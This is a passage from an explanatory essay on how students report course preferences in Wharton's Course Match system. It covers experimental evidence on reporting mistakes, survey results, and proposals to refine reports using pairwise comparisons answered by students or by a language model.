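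Students had more trouble reporting how much they liked each course than ranking the courses. Suppose a student numbers her courses from most to least liked. If her values are additive, a schedule with courses 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 is better than one with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, whatever the exact values. But whether courses 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 are better than courses 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 depends on whether her two favourites are good enough to make up for the other three. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more common in the second kind of comparison. Part of the difference arose because these comparisons were often close, but 15 points remained after Budish and Kessler adjusted for this.

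Students with above-average grades contradicted themselves about four percentage points less often, although this difference was only marginally significant. If the pattern is real, a complicated reporting language could give better schedules to students who are already doing well.

### Why students made so few adjustments

With 25 courses, each student could have adjusted 300 pairs. On average they adjusted 1.08, about half upwards and half downwards, and at least half of the students made no adjustments. They may have seen few complementarities among these courses, or they may have found it hard to think of them and put numbers on them.

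The adjustments that students did make seem to have been reasonably accurate. Contradictions were about four points less common in the 87 comparisons where an adjustment applied, although the sample is too small to rule out chance. This suggests that students could use the tool to report preferences about combinations, but they may have left out others because they had only ten minutes and little training.

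Some evidence also suggests that students cared about combinations they couldn't report. Wharton staff and faculty had suggested that students like a balanced schedule, with class every day from Monday to Thursday, and dislike long gaps between classes on the same day. When students' reported preferences ranked an unbalanced schedule above a balanced one, contradictions were 15 percentage points more common than usual. This result is statistically significant but rests on only 15 contradictions. The effect for long gaps was about three percentage points and not significant.

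A more direct test would be to check preferential independence, for example by asking Nadia whether she prefers the laboratory or marketing with the lectures in her schedule, and then without them. The experiment included no questions designed to test this, so its results don't show how many complementarities students left out.

### Course Match in everyday use

Wharton kept the same basic language when it introduced Course Match in 2013, but trained students to use it, especially to report how strongly they preferred one course to another. It also showed students many more than their top ten schedules, so they could check the ranking of schedules they were more likely to get. Because students in the experiment had found A-CEEI harder to understand than the auction, the school also began showing students the final prices.

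The school's annual surveys show a large improvement after the change. The table gives the percentage of students who answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale.

| | Auction, 2013 | Course Match, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The course registration system is effective | 24% | 53% |
| I was satisfied with my schedule | 45% | 64% |
| The system allows for a fair allocation | 28% | 65% |

The auction's ratings were unusually low in its last year. Its effectiveness rating had been 43% in 2010 and 2011 and 34% in 2012, so the improvement was 10 points over 2010, compared with 29 over the auction's last year. The other two questions were first asked in 2013, so they have no earlier figures.

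Budish and colleagues see the surveys as indirect evidence that students could report their preferences successfully. The surveys are weaker evidence about complementarities. Students may have been happier because popular courses were spread more evenly or because they no longer had to guess how much to bid, and they would have had both benefits even if nobody had adjusted the value of any pair of courses.

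It is hard to find out how often students adjust pairs when choosing real courses. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) criticizes studies of Course Match for not releasing their data. Wharton still offers these adjustments, and its student page for autumn 2026 advises students to give a pair a negative value if they don't want both courses.

Some other universities that use Course Match have chosen a simpler language. Columbia Business School's *Course Match Course Selection Guide* asks students to sort courses into four groups, from "Favorite" to "Acceptable", and to rank them within each group. The University of Toronto's *A Guide to Using Course Match* describes similar groups. Columbia's students can also limit how many courses they get from a list, which would handle the seven probability courses in one step. But neither language seems to let Nadia say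 that she wants two courses only together.

Ranking courses spares students from reporting the numbers that gave them the most trouble in the experiment. The computer still needs values to decide whether two favourites are worth more than three courses a student likes less, so it derives them from the groups and ranks. Students can no longer make mistakes in reporting these values, but the values may not reflect their preferences very well.

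### Learning from comparisons

Since people seem to find it easier to compare two schedules than to value courses, a computer could use comparisons to correct their reports. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, propose the following procedure:

1. Students enter values and adjustments in Course Match as usual.
2. The computer trains a small neural network for each student, which predicts the value of any schedule from that student's report.
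3. It estimates prices, so that it can concentrate on schedules the student is likely to be able to afford.
4. It repeatedly asks the student which of two schedules is better, and retrains the network after each answer.
5. It calculates the final prices and schedules from the networks' predictions.

Students can skip the questions or stop at any time. Each student has a separate network so that nobody can affect the model of someone else's preferences.

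An example from the paper shows how the answers correct mistakes. A student wants two of four courses and can afford any pair except courses 1 and 2. For simplicity, the example assumes her preferences are additive.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Best affordable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 |
| Reported values | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 |
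| Estimates after the first answer | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 |
| Estimates after the second answer | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 |

In the first question, she compares courses 2 and 4 with courses 1 and 4. She prefers courses 1 and 4, so the computer raises its estimate for course 1 and lowers the one for course 2. Her second answer, that courses 1 and 3 are better still, corrects the order of the estimates for courses 3 and 4. The estimates are still not her true values, but she now gets a schedule worth 135 to her instead of 110.

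The computer needs fewer questions because it keeps a sorted list of the schedules it has asked about. The student compares a new schedule with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the half where the new schedule belongs, and so on. With 25 answers, the computer can sort at least ten schedules and so infer which of any two the student prefers. A neural network can also learn that courses are worth more together, even if the student never entered an adjustment.

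Soumalias and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated groups of 100 students, with 25 courses and 25% more seats than the students wanted in total. In the table, 100 is the average value students would get if the computer knew their true preferences.

| Procedure | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 76.5 | 30.3 |
| Course Match | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Course Match plus 10 random questions | 79.9 | 42.2 |
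| Course Match plus 10 chosen questions | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| Course Match plus 20 chosen questions | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Course Match if nobody made reporting mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |

In these simulations, students lost about 20 points because of mistakes and only about one because of the limits of the pair language. But pairs can describe these simulated students' preferences very well, because the students cared about individual courses and about groups of complements and substitutes, and not about balanced weeks.

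### How much depends on the assumed mistakes

The gains are large because the simulated students make many mistakes. They leave out half of their course values, starting with the courses they like least, and about half of the adjustments they could have reported. The values they do report have random errors with a standard deviation of 23 points. Soumalias and colleagues chose these figures so that the simulated reports resemble those in Budish and Kessler's experiment.

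Other assumptions could fit the same experiment. Participants valued an average of 12.45 of the 25 courses, and the simulation assumes they forgot the rest. But the instructions recommended valuing at least 12, and some students may not have wanted the others. Soumalias and colleagues also write that about 16% of students would have preferred another schedule, but that figure is the share of comparisons that contradicted the students' reports.

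The same problem affects the adjustments. The simulation assumes that students had about twice as many complementarities and substitutes to report as they entered. In another version, students' preferences are purely additive, and the researchers chose the mistakes to match the rate and size of contradictions in the experiment. Ten questions raised the average student's value by 9.0% in that version, compared with 10.5% in the main one. The method therefore seems useful whether or not students have many complementarities, so its success isn't evidence that they do.

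The procedure helped less when students made fewer mistakes in their initial reports, but it still did better than ordinary Course Match when they made about half as many. When the error settings were 50% larger, asking ten questions raised the average value by 24.2%.

The main simulations also assume that students never make a mistake when comparing two schedules. In Budish and Kessler's experiment, 115 students got different schedules from the two systems and compared them twice, and 17 of them reversed their answer. If the reversals came from independent mistakes, students got about 8% of these answers wrong, though some may have liked both schedules equally and had no way to say so.

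### Letting a language model answer the questions

Most students may be unwilling to make more than twenty comparisons. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a student could instead write one description of what they want, which a language model could use to answer about 300 comparisons. The description could mention that two courses go well together. It could also mention that the student would like a day off, which pair adjustments can't easily express.

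For each comparison, the language model lists how the courses in both schedules fit the description, looks for complements and substitutes, and then chooses. In simulations, this method raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3% over the schedules their original reports produced, while 20 answers from the students themselves raised it by 14.2%. The language model got only 72% of its answers right, but it answered many more questions, and the researchers trained the students' neural networks in a way that tolerates wrong answers. About a quarter of students ended up with a worse schedule than before.

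Without the step-by-step instructions, accuracy fell to 60% and the gain fell to a statistically insignificant 3.3%. In a separate test with randomly generated errors, answers that were right 60% of the time still helped slightly, but those that were right 55% of the time made schedules about 14% worse than schedules based on the original reports.

These gains also depend on how many mistakes students make. When the researchers halved the error settings, the gain fell from 19.3% to 3.9%, which was not statistically significant, and the method helped in only 52% of cases. The simulation also gave every course unlimited seats, so it tested how well the computer learned each student's preferences but not how a whole school would fare.

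Another language model wrote the descriptions from the simulated students' exact values, including their complements and substitutes. Real students might forget to mention a combination in a paragraph for the same reasons they might forget to enter an adjustment. The main tests used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A short trial with OpenAI's o1 reached over 80% accuracy before the researchers stopped it because of the cost. Newer models would probably do better, but even a perfect model would miss a complementarity that the student hadn't mentioned.

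An experiment suggests that this is a serious concern. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants wrote instructions for one AI agent and made choices that another could learn from. Some participants' preferences were better predicted by the first agent and others' by the second. When participants had to pick one agent to decide for them, they didn't pick the better one significantly more often than chance. The paper concludes that people have difficulty describing their preferences and that a few choices can be an effective alternative.

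A school could combine the two methods by asking each student to make a few comparisons and checking how often the language model gave the same answers. If the answers often differed, the computer could rely on the student's own. Nadia might reveal what her description had left out with a single comparison between a schedule with both the laboratory and the lectures and a schedule with only one of them.
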